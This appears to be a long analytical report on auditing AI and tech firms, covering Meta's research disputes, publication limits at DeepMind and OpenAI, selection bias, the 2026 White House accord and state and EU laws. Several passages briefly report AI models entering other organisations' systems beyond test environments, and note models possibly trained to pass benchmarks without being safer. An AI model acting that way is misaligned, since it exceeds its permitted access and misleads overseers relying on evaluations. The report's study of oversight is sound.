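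Sattizahn also said that when his team in Germany heard about adults making sexual demands of children in virtual reality, Meta ordered the researchers to erase the evidence. Meta replied that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. In his written answers to the senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he said the team had interviewed a mother, who consented, and had recorded nothing that could identify the child. If he is right, the law did not require the deletion. A court or regulator could check his account against the consent form and the interview plan, if both still exist.

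Meta denied that its lawyers edited results and said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn answered that lawyers had edited nearly every report he produced after 2021. He did not dispute the number of studies, some of which the six researchers had carried out themselves. Meta did not say how many proposals it had refused or how many reports had changed in review, so the figure gives little information about selection. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office, based on the researchers' documents, describes guidance not to ask teenagers questions that might prompt them to discuss dieting or body image. A survey that followed this guidance would count as an approved study but would find no problem with dieting or body image, because it would avoid those subjects.

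In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams ruled on four sets of messages that Meta researchers exchanged in 2022 and 2023, when families and schools were already suing the company. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* summarises them. In two sets, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages. A third set concerned efforts to block or redesign a study of teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned a presentation for executives about harmful content.

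Williams found that privilege did not protect the messages, because it does not cover legal advice that a client uses to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She needed only probable cause for this finding and did not decide whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta called the discussions with lawyers "routine, appropriate" (Engadget, *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). In January 2026, the judge refused to reconsider (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). In July, the appeals court declined to overturn the order, finding no clear and indisputable error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had led a group of business organisations opposing the order.

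Peter Kang, a federal judge in California, read the same four documents and reached the opposite conclusion (Berman, 2026, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*). Kang agreed that privilege would not cover advice to destroy evidence, but Meta said it still had the versions that predated the lawyers' advice. In one case the researchers had discussed changing a study proposal but never did. In another they had changed a set of slides, but anyone could compare the old slides with the new ones. Kang let Meta keep the lawyers' messages private and ordered it to hand over the earlier versions. He added that his ruling would lose its basis if those versions did not exist.

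The rulings differ partly because the two courts apply different law. Kang's ruling is more useful to an internal auditor because it shows that old drafts can protect everyone. The drafts let an outsider see what the lawyers changed, and they were Meta's best defense against the accusation that it had destroyed evidence.

In August, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in charge of the states' case against Meta, narrowed the protection further. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she considers a lawyer's comments on research in progress to be business advice, which privilege does not cover. She protected one document that contained only a lawyer's legal opinion, and she doubted whether Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook. She also said that even if a lawyer's instruction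 to change a report is privileged, a witness can describe what the report contained before the change. California's state courts use a different test, so a company can't be sure in advance which of its audit discussions will stay private, but sending a copy to a lawyer is not enough to protect them.

### Newer rules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Competition gives AI developers another reason to hold back research. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the changes made it harder to publish work that might reveal valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing and had updated its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to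 the field.

The report relied on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). It describes two restrictions that deserve different judgements. A temporary embargo on a new training method protects a real commercial advantage. Blocking research into product weaknesses might be justified until engineers have fixed them, but after that it mostly protects the company's reputation. One employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had stopped a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with a competitor's, and another about weaknesses in ChatGPT, which might have looked like an attack on OpenAI. If so, reviewers were avoiding controversy in general, not only bad news about Google.

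A company that restricts publication may also lose the people who do this research. Nolan cites the data firm Zeki, which found that DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Zeki suggests that the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. But competitors offered very large salaries and equity over the same period, and the data can't separate these causes.

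In December 2025, WIRED reported claims by four people close to OpenAI that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. One economist who left, Tom Cunningham, had written to colleagues about a growing tension between careful analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but also had to build solutions because it was a leading developer of AI. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research under its first chief economist.

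This is weaker evidence than the court records on Meta, because most of the sources were anonymous and the report did not identify a finished study that OpenAI had suppressed. Kwon's argument is also reasonable as a position on company spending, but it is less convincing as a rule for deciding which results to release, since a study of job losses can be accurate even if no one has a solution.

### What selection does to the evidence

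Published audits can mislead even if every report is accurate, because companies may publish good results more often than bad ones. Suppose a company completes 100 audits, and 40 find a serious problem. If it publishes 80 per cent of the clean results and 20 per cent of the bad ones, readers see 48 clean reports and 8 bad ones. Only 14 per cent of the published reports describe a serious problem, compared with 40 per cent of all the audits.

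The distortion depends on the ratio between the two publication rates. Here, a clean result is four times as likely to be published as a bad one. If the company published half as many of each, readers would see 24 clean reports and 4 bad ones, and the bad share would still be 14 per cent. A company can therefore double the number of audits it publishes without giving a truer picture.

Of the 44 unpublished audits, 32 (73 per cent) found a serious problem. A reader who knows about this preference should therefore take silence about a particular audit as a bad sign. Softer wording can also hide problems in the audits that are published. If reviewers rewrite half of the eight bad reports so that readers miss the problem, the share of published reports that visibly show a serious problem drops to 4 in 56, or 7 per cent.

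Nobody knows what share of internal AI audits is published, but medicine shows how much selective publication can distort the record. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of 12 antidepressants with the files of the US drug regulator, which had received the results of all 74 trials. The regulator considered 38 of them favourable, and all but one of those were published in journals. Of the other 36, only three were published as unfavourable, 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective, and 22 were not published. As a result, 94 per cent of the trials in journals appeared successful, while the regulator's figure for all the trials was 51 per cent.

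### Ways to reduce the bias

Turner's team could measure the bias only because somebody outside the drug companies had a complete list of trials. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before they began. An AI company could similarly register each audit with an outside body, listing the system, the audit criterion and the date it expects a result. If a study stopped halfway, as Project Mercury did, outsiders could then see that its result was missing.

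Registration would reveal some product plans, though the outside body could keep the entries sealed for a year. It would also add paperwork to the quick, exploratory tests that auditors need to find unexpected problems. Staff could avoid the register by running an informal test first and registering only if the result looked good. The register would also omit studies that lawyers blocked, unless the company had to register those refusals too.

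Publishing counts is easier than publishing full audits. If the company in the example said only that it had done 100 audits, readers could work out that between 8 and 52 of them found a serious problem, depending on how many of the 44 unpublished audits did. If it also published the outcome of every audit, without any details, readers would know that the figure was 40.

| What the company publishes (illustrative) | What readers can conclude |
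|---|---|
| 56 selected reports | 14 per cent of the reports describe a serious problem |
| The same reports and the total number of audits | Between 8 and 52 per cent of audits found one |
| The outcome of all 100 audits | 40 per cent found one |
| The outcome of all 100, after staff stop recording half the serious problems | 20 per cent appear to have found one |

Counts are easy to manipulate. A company that found serious problems in 40 of 100 audits could halve that rate to 20 per cent by adding 100 trivial audits that found none. Readers therefore need to know what counts as an audit and how the company decides that a problem is serious. Totals alone, such as Microsoft's and Meta's, are much less useful than counts that include outcomes.

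Under a fixed disclosure rule, a company can't wait to see an audit's result before deciding whether or when to publish it. The company could promise, for example, to publish every serious finding 90 days after fixing it, and no later than six months after discovering it. Such a rule would also have prevented most of the argument over late model cards. The six-month limit might force the company to describe a weakness it hasn't yet repaired, so the rule would need a security exception, and someone other than the product's managers should decide when the exception applies. Managers would also press auditors to rate findings "moderate" instead of "serious", so a sudden rise in moderate findings after the rule took effect would be a warning sign.

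Confidential reports to a regulator avoid some of these drawbacks, because the regulator can see secrets that the public can't. Under Meta's settlement with the states, for example, Meta and the states will jointly choose an outside auditor, who will have access to the company's staff, systems and raw data and will report to a committee of state attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but Bansal and Hendrix (2026) note in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

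The public will get only summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents would therefore be unlikely to see the data they need to judge the platforms. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the auditor, too, will have limited access, covering only material that is not privileged. This gives Meta a reason to send more sensitive research through lawyers, although the August ruling on business advice limits how far that would work. Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege at the hearing where she approved the agreement (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

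The settlement also creates a research foundation, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Meta will give the foundation data from users who consent. Outside researchers can then publish what they find without waiting for Meta to release its own work. But the users who consent may not be the ones in the most trouble.

Whistleblowers are a last resort when these arrangements fail. Haugen and the six researchers made public a great deal that no company report had mentioned, and legal protection makes others more likely to do the same. But such disclosures come late. Sattizahn testified more than three years after he began studying virtual reality. They are also selective, because people who want to expose a danger choose the most alarming documents, so readers may overestimate a problem from leaks as easily as they underestimate it from press releases. Leaks can also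 make a company more secretive. Sattizahn said that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta closed internal discussion groups and that safety teams could no longer share what they had learned.

All of these remedies could lead staff to stop writing problems down. People who fear disclosure may discuss a finding by telephone, or describe a failure as an "opportunity". In the last row of the table, staff record only 20 of the 40 serious problems. The public's figure of 20 per cent is still closer to the truth than 14 per cent, but the company has no record of the other 20 problems and is less likely to fix them. A head of internal audit should be suspicious if serious findings fall sharply after a lawsuit or a leak while the products stay the same.

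American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, which gives them a reason to put the mistakes in writing. A regulator could offer AI companies something similar by agreeing not to base a fine on a promptly reported finding if the company fixes the problem on time. People harmed by the system would need to keep their right to sue, or the company could avoid paying for a serious failure just by reporting it. Some fear of lawsuits would remain, but a recorded problem would at least be less dangerous to the company than one its auditors had found and kept to themselves.

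## What voluntary promises and laws require

Until recently, AI companies had very few auditing obligations to regulators, so regulators had little room to offer leniency. Since 2023, governments have obtained safety promises from the largest developers, and several have passed laws.

| Instrument | Legal force | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Voluntary | Internal and external red-teaming, and public reports |
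| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | An internal team that checks safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but one way to show compliance with the AI Act | An internal audit function or equivalent, and outside testing in most cases |
| EU AI Act | Law | Documents, tests and risk management, with outside assessment for a few kinds of system |
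| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Documents and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, from January 2027 | Documents and incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, from January 2027 | Documents and incident reports, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Law, enforced since July 2023 | A yearly outside audit of AI hiring tools, with a public summary |

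Only the 2026 accord and the EU's Code of Practice, both voluntary, call for an internal audit or something close to one. Illinois and New York City require an outside audit by law. California and New York State require only documents and incident reports, although a false statement in those documents can lead to a fine.

### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises included having employees and outsiders try to break their models before release, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and publishing reports on their models' abilities and limits.

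The companies' promises to the White House did not include an internal audit. A company could keep its promise to red-team without deciding beforehand what result would count as a failure or telling its board what the testers found. The White House appointed no one to check whether companies kept their promises and set no penalty for breaking them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies two years later. The researchers broke each promise into criteria and looked for public evidence that the company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was a little over 50 per cent. The six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent, went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies did worst on protecting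 their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed, and there are good reasons not to describe a security system in public. Apple also had a year less than the first group to show results. The scores are best read as a measure of how much an outsider could confirm, and they were low. The researchers concluded that what companies had actually done remained "highly uncertain based on public information".

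They partly blamed vague wording. If the maker of the hiring program had promised to test it for "societal risks", a trial with 20 invented CVs would arguably have kept that promise, and so would a full audit with thousands of real ones. But they said the main flaw was that the White House had created no way to monitor the companies or inform the public. Even a voluntary scheme could have avoided this. The researchers noted that White House commitments from 2024 on sexual images made or shared without consent already followed some of their recommendations.

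### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a new promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Three of the companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test environment, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

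The signed text, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is about a page long. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. The text starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", then sets out four layers of controls and audits, which resemble the three lines model with an outside auditor added.

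| Layer | What the company promises | Nearest equivalent in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' abilities and alignment in training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | The first and second lines |
| Internal team | To give a team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The second line or internal audit, depending on whom the team reports to |
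| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess whether the controls work | None |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive reports from all of these people and see that problems are fixed | The board |

The board committee is the most useful provision for an internal auditor. In 2024, Schuett found no internal audit function at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The new team would come close to being an internal audit function if it reported to independent directors and had not built the controls it checks. But the accord doesn't stop a company from giving the job to the safety engineers who designed the controls, or from letting their usual manager decide their pay.

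The standard is also weak. The internal team and the outside auditor must both judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If the hiring company set its minimum ratio at 0.6, a control that let through a version with a ratio of 0.7 would be operating as intended. The accord does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings, though it presents the four layers as a reason for public confidence. It also does not define a qualified auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, though her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements.

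Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that about ten people would sit on a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In defence of the accord, he also said that the models were so complex that it was very hard for someone from outside to examine them, even though the accord relies partly on outside auditors.

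A company that breaks a voluntary promise could still face legal action. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, which might include a company that advertised an audit it never had. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

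Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for internal evaluation, independent outside assessment and compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Its missing signature therefore doesn't appear to reflect a general dislike of oversight. A rule limited to those models might well cost Microsoft less than it would cost some of its rivals, but it would be much stricter than anything in the accord.

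The accord's origin may help explain its generality, since a text that six competitors and a president can accept within days is unlikely to settle who may overrule an auditor. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports from an unnamed source that Meta's chief executive began thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before. Stan cites reports that he then drafted it.

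### The first deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that followed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

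The auditors arrive a month before the standards are due, which is awkward. Without a standard, they can describe what the company does but can't record a finding. If they help write the standards in January, they will be judging partly their own work later in the year. It would have been better to reverse the two dates, or to have the board committee approve the standards before any audit began.

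The description of the job has also changed. In September, the internal team was to check whether the controls worked. In December, the White House said the team and the auditor were there "to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model for dangerous behaviour is itself a control, so someone else has to check how well it works. The new wording may only be loose drafting by a press office, but a company that took it literally could rename its existing monitoring staff and still have nobody in the role that the accord described.

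Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every date by appointing a team, signing a contract, adopting a standard and holding a meeting, before anyone had tested any controls. If it missed a date, it would face some bad publicity and perhaps a harder conversation with the task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

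### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year before the White House accord. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These duties concern catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The law does not cover a hiring program that turns away qualified women, however many it affects.

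Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover the company's internal governance and its use of outside assessors, but the law does not require internal or outside audits. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

SB 53 gives legal force to promises that were previously voluntary, because a developer must follow the framework it has published. If a developer promises in its framework that an internal audit team will review every dangerous-capability test, skipping a review breaks the law, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

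It also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer reviewing a draft framework will prefer "we may conduct internal reviews as appropriate" to "our auditors test every release", because the vaguer promise is hard to break. A developer that regrets an exact promise can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This at least leaves a public record, so outsiders can compare versions to see which promises disappeared and what explanation the company gave.

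Besides publishing documents, developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to a manager with power to act. This protection covers much of a frontier developer's safety team. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and pass them to their directors every quarter, which is the closest the law comes to giving internal auditors a route to the board.

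The fine is small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, and delaying an important model by even a few days could cost it more. Fines for several violations would add up, and a public case could frighten customers and investors. Still, a manager willing to ignore an auditor would not change course because of the fine alone.

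New York's RAISE Act is similar. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not require internal or outside audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

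Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The first audits are due in 2028.

The law requires an outside audit, but it could also strengthen internal auditing. A company that expects an auditor every year has a reason to look for problems beforehand, and the outside auditor will want records of who tested what. Similarly, outside auditors of company accounts often use internal auditors' work. The danger is that the internal team spends its year preparing files for the outside auditor, which Power called decoupling. An executive can detect this by asking how many of the team's findings concerned a model's behaviour and how many concerned a missing document.

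The effect of these laws will also depend on how states apply them. Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. One choice that matters for internal auditors is whether the attorney general accepts a framework with almost no specifics about internal governance. If the first vague frameworks pass without comment, other companies' lawyers will copy them.

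### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test these models, reduce any serious risks they find, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not mention an internal audit function for them. The details of these duties are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and which was published in July 2025. A developer can sign the code to show that it complies with the Act, or demonstrate compliance in another way.

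Commitment 8 of the code's chapter on safety and security is about who inside the company is responsible for serious risks. It separates four jobs:

- overseeing how the company manages the risks
- owning the risks from particular models
- supporting and monitoring the people who own them
- giving assurance that the whole process is adequate

The assurance must go to the board in its supervisory role or to another suitably independent body. The code suggests that a chief audit executive or head of internal audit provide it, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent". The code requires outside assurance only where appropriate.

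This is the clearest request for internal auditing in any of the instruments, and it closely follows the three lines model. It is unclear what counts as "equivalent" to an internal audit function. A safety team that reports to the head of research might claim to qualify, although it would fail most of the auditing profession's tests of independence. The EU's AI Office can ask the company to explain its choice, and the explanation should name the person who can remove the head of the team.

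Most leading developers signed the European code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the White House accord, had therefore already accepted a more precise version of its main idea. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and requirements that it thought went beyond the Act. Fourteen months later, its chief executive reportedly drafted an American agreement that included an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. Meta had other objections to the European code, but one obvious difference between the two is that a regulator backs the European one.

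The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum for a single violation in California. The fine is for breaching the Act, not for ignoring the code, so a signatory without an internal audit function could argue that it controlled its risks in some other way.

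The hiring program comes under a different part of the Act, which treats systems that select job applicants as high-risk. From December 2027, its maker will have to keep technical documentation, manage risks and run a quality management system. Before selling the program, the maker will also have to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, but may do this assessment itself, as with most high-risk systems. The Act does not require the assessors to be separate from the builders, so the maker may produce an evaluation and a signed declaration without any audit.

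The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. Its head reports directly to the board and can't be removed without the board's approval. This isn't a full internal audit function, since compliance staff also advise the business, but it protects them from retaliation by product managers in a way that no American AI law does.

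### New York City's hiring law

New York City has the longest experience with a compulsory AI audit. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor can't work for the employer or the tool's maker, so an internal audit by either company doesn't satisfy the law.

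For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13.

The study could not show that the other 373 broke the law, because the law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. An employer whose recruiters look at the score alongside everything else can decide that the law does not apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone.

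An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may use one in a way that the rules don't cover, or may be breaking the law. The compliance rate could therefore be anywhere from under 5 per cent, if the law covered all 391 employers, to 100 per cent, if it covered only the 18 that posted audits. Wright and colleagues called this problem "null compliance", because missing documents don't show whether the employer was required to post them.

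In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcing the law had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. This is not surprising, because an applicant who sees no notice has no reason to think that a program made the decision.

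The penalties are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that ignored the law for a year could owe about $546,000 for a single tool. A fine that large would be worth avoiding, but it deters little if the city rarely identifies violations. An employer must also weigh the fine against the risk of publishing a bad audit result, which a rejected applicant could use in a discrimination claim.

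The law requires employers to publish the ratios between groups' selection rates but does not set a minimum, so even an employer that complied fully could audit the hiring program, publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the program. Discrimination law might still apply, and publicity might embarrass the employer into changing the program, but the audit law itself would not require a change.

A small change would make it easier to tell why an employer has published no audit. The city could require every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement containing either its audit or its reason for thinking the law doesn't apply. Investigators could then check a sample of the reasons. The frontier laws largely avoid this problem because they cover companies based on revenue and computing power, and so few companies qualify that an official could list them. But these laws could easily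 recreate the problem at a lower level by letting each company decide which models or incidents are serious enough to report.

### The case for voluntary rules

Supporters of voluntary rules argue that companies can agree on them quickly, that engineers understand the technology better than legislators do, and that people speak more openly when they don't fear a penalty. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, on the day of the accord, the American vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step but says it leaves questions unanswered.

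Voluntary promises do take less time to agree on than laws take to come into force. If Gold's source is right, the accord took about a week. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, another set of voluntary principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed in Britain, took about two months to negotiate. The EU needed more than five years to go from the first draft of its AI Act to enforcement against general-purpose models. But California's SB 53 came into force only about a year after it was introduced, nine months before the accord existed. The accord should produce a hired auditor sooner than Illinois does, but it may not produce a finished audit sooner, and we can't compare the two because only Illinois has set a date.

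The argument from expertise is stronger. Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force on AI. A law that specified which tests an auditor must run could also become obsolete within months. The accord's signatories have sensibly agreed to meet regularly and update their standards. However, a government can use industry's expertise without giving up the power to enforce. SB 53 lets each company write its own framework, and the European code lets a company propose an equivalent to internal audit. Microsoft similarly recommends that governments build on industry's practices while keeping authority over the requirements.

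Companies' record on candour is discouraging. The 2023 commitments carried no penalty, so companies risked little by explaining how they kept them, yet two years later outsiders still couldn't tell what most companies had done. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed embarrassing incidents, including four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without permission. But SB 53 was already in force, and some of the victims would probably have noticed anyway, so these disclosures are poor evidence of what companies would reveal by choice.

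People may speak more candidly inside a company than outside it. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into other companies' systems. If the report is accurate, employees spoke up, but executives failed to act on what they said. Neither voluntary rules nor SB 53 made the executives heed the warnings. Under the accord, an internal team could take such a warning to independent directors, which might have helped if the executives had not chosen the team's members and set its agenda.

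### When a promise becomes expensive

The main objection to voluntary rules is that a company can drop them when they start to cost money, which is also when they matter most. It can do this quietly, by interpreting a promise in whatever way suits a launch. Google did so when it published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and OpenAI did so when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. No authority could overrule either company's interpretation.

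Some voluntary promises include conditions under which the company can relax them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The reasoning is understandable, since one company's restraint achieves less if another releases the same capability. But if every developer reserves this right, a release by the least careful one can allow all the others to relax their requirements. A law that binds every developer equally removes this justification for weaker safeguards, at least within its territory.

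A promise to a government can also matter less once a new administration takes office. The companies made the 2023 commitments to President Biden, whose successor revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office. The commitments did not formally end, but the officials who had negotiated them were gone. The 2026 accord depends just as heavily on the interest of one administration, though its text raises the possibility of more durable rules: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

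OpenAI's pauses in 2026, however, came partly from a threshold the company had written itself, and they show that a voluntary rule can hold even when it is expensive to follow. But that rule was specific, the incidents were public, and politicians were demanding action. An internal auditor's unpublicised finding, such as a ratio of 0.7 in a product that customers like, has none of these advantages.

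The laws don't clearly do better. Outsiders can't tell whether most employers comply with Local Law 144, which is binding, while most of the largest developers could show that they had kept well over half of their voluntary 2023 commitments. The comparison isn't fair, because a few famous companies under constant scrutiny differ from hundreds of ordinary employers, but it suggests that a law achieves little when nobody knows who is covered or checks whether they comply. A voluntary promise with a named auditor, a fixed standard and a public result could be worth more than such a law. So far, the accord sets a date for hiring the auditor and a later date for the standard, but includes no commitment to publish the result.

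Some critics would rely on the courts instead. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. OpenAI already faces a class action over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, under a California computer fraud law much older than SB 53. Damages are not capped at $1 million, so a lawsuit could cost a developer far more than a regulator's fine. It could also bring the company's internal audit reports into court, as the states' case against Meta did with Meta's research.

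## How an outsider can check an internal audit

A lawsuit can force a company to make an internal audit report public, but usually years after the audit. Outsiders who want to judge a company's account of its own system sooner can use four kinds of check, ranging from reading what the company has published to sending in auditors.

| Check | What the outsider needs | What it can confirm | What it can't confirm |
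|---|---|---|---|
| Read the claims against the evidence | The published report | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Whether the evidence is true or complete |
| Repeat the tests | The same version of the system and a description of the method | Whether the company reported its results accurately | Whether it ran the right tests |
| Review the internal report | The unpublished text, and staff who will answer questions | Whether the omitted material changes the conclusion | Whether the staff's answers are true |
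| Carry out a full third-party audit | Systems, records and staff of the auditor's choosing | Whether the company's controls work, within the audit's scope | Anything outside the scope, or that the company has hidden well |

### Reading the claims against the evidence

Suppose the hiring company announces that its program treats women fairly. An appendix shows that the company tested the program on 100 men and 100 women, and that it picked 30 of the men and 27 of the women. The women's selection rate was 0.9 times the men's, which is above the limit of 0.8. But with so few applicants, the data are consistent with any ratio from about 0.58 to 1.40. A reader can calculate this range from the appendix alone and conclude that the company hasn't shown the program to be fair, although it may be.

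In May 2026, a much longer document, Anthropic's February risk report, failed the same kind of check. It had argued that there was little danger of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D), the work of building better AI. METR (2026), which had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report the year before, found that the risk report did not adequately support this conclusion. Alongside its original review, METR published an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR was criticising the argument, and the conclusion could still have been right.

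Precise claims are the easiest to check in this way, but safety claims are often vague. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies has run ahead of the science. She points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies do publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but even an outsider who confirms a high score can't easily tell whether training made the model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmark.

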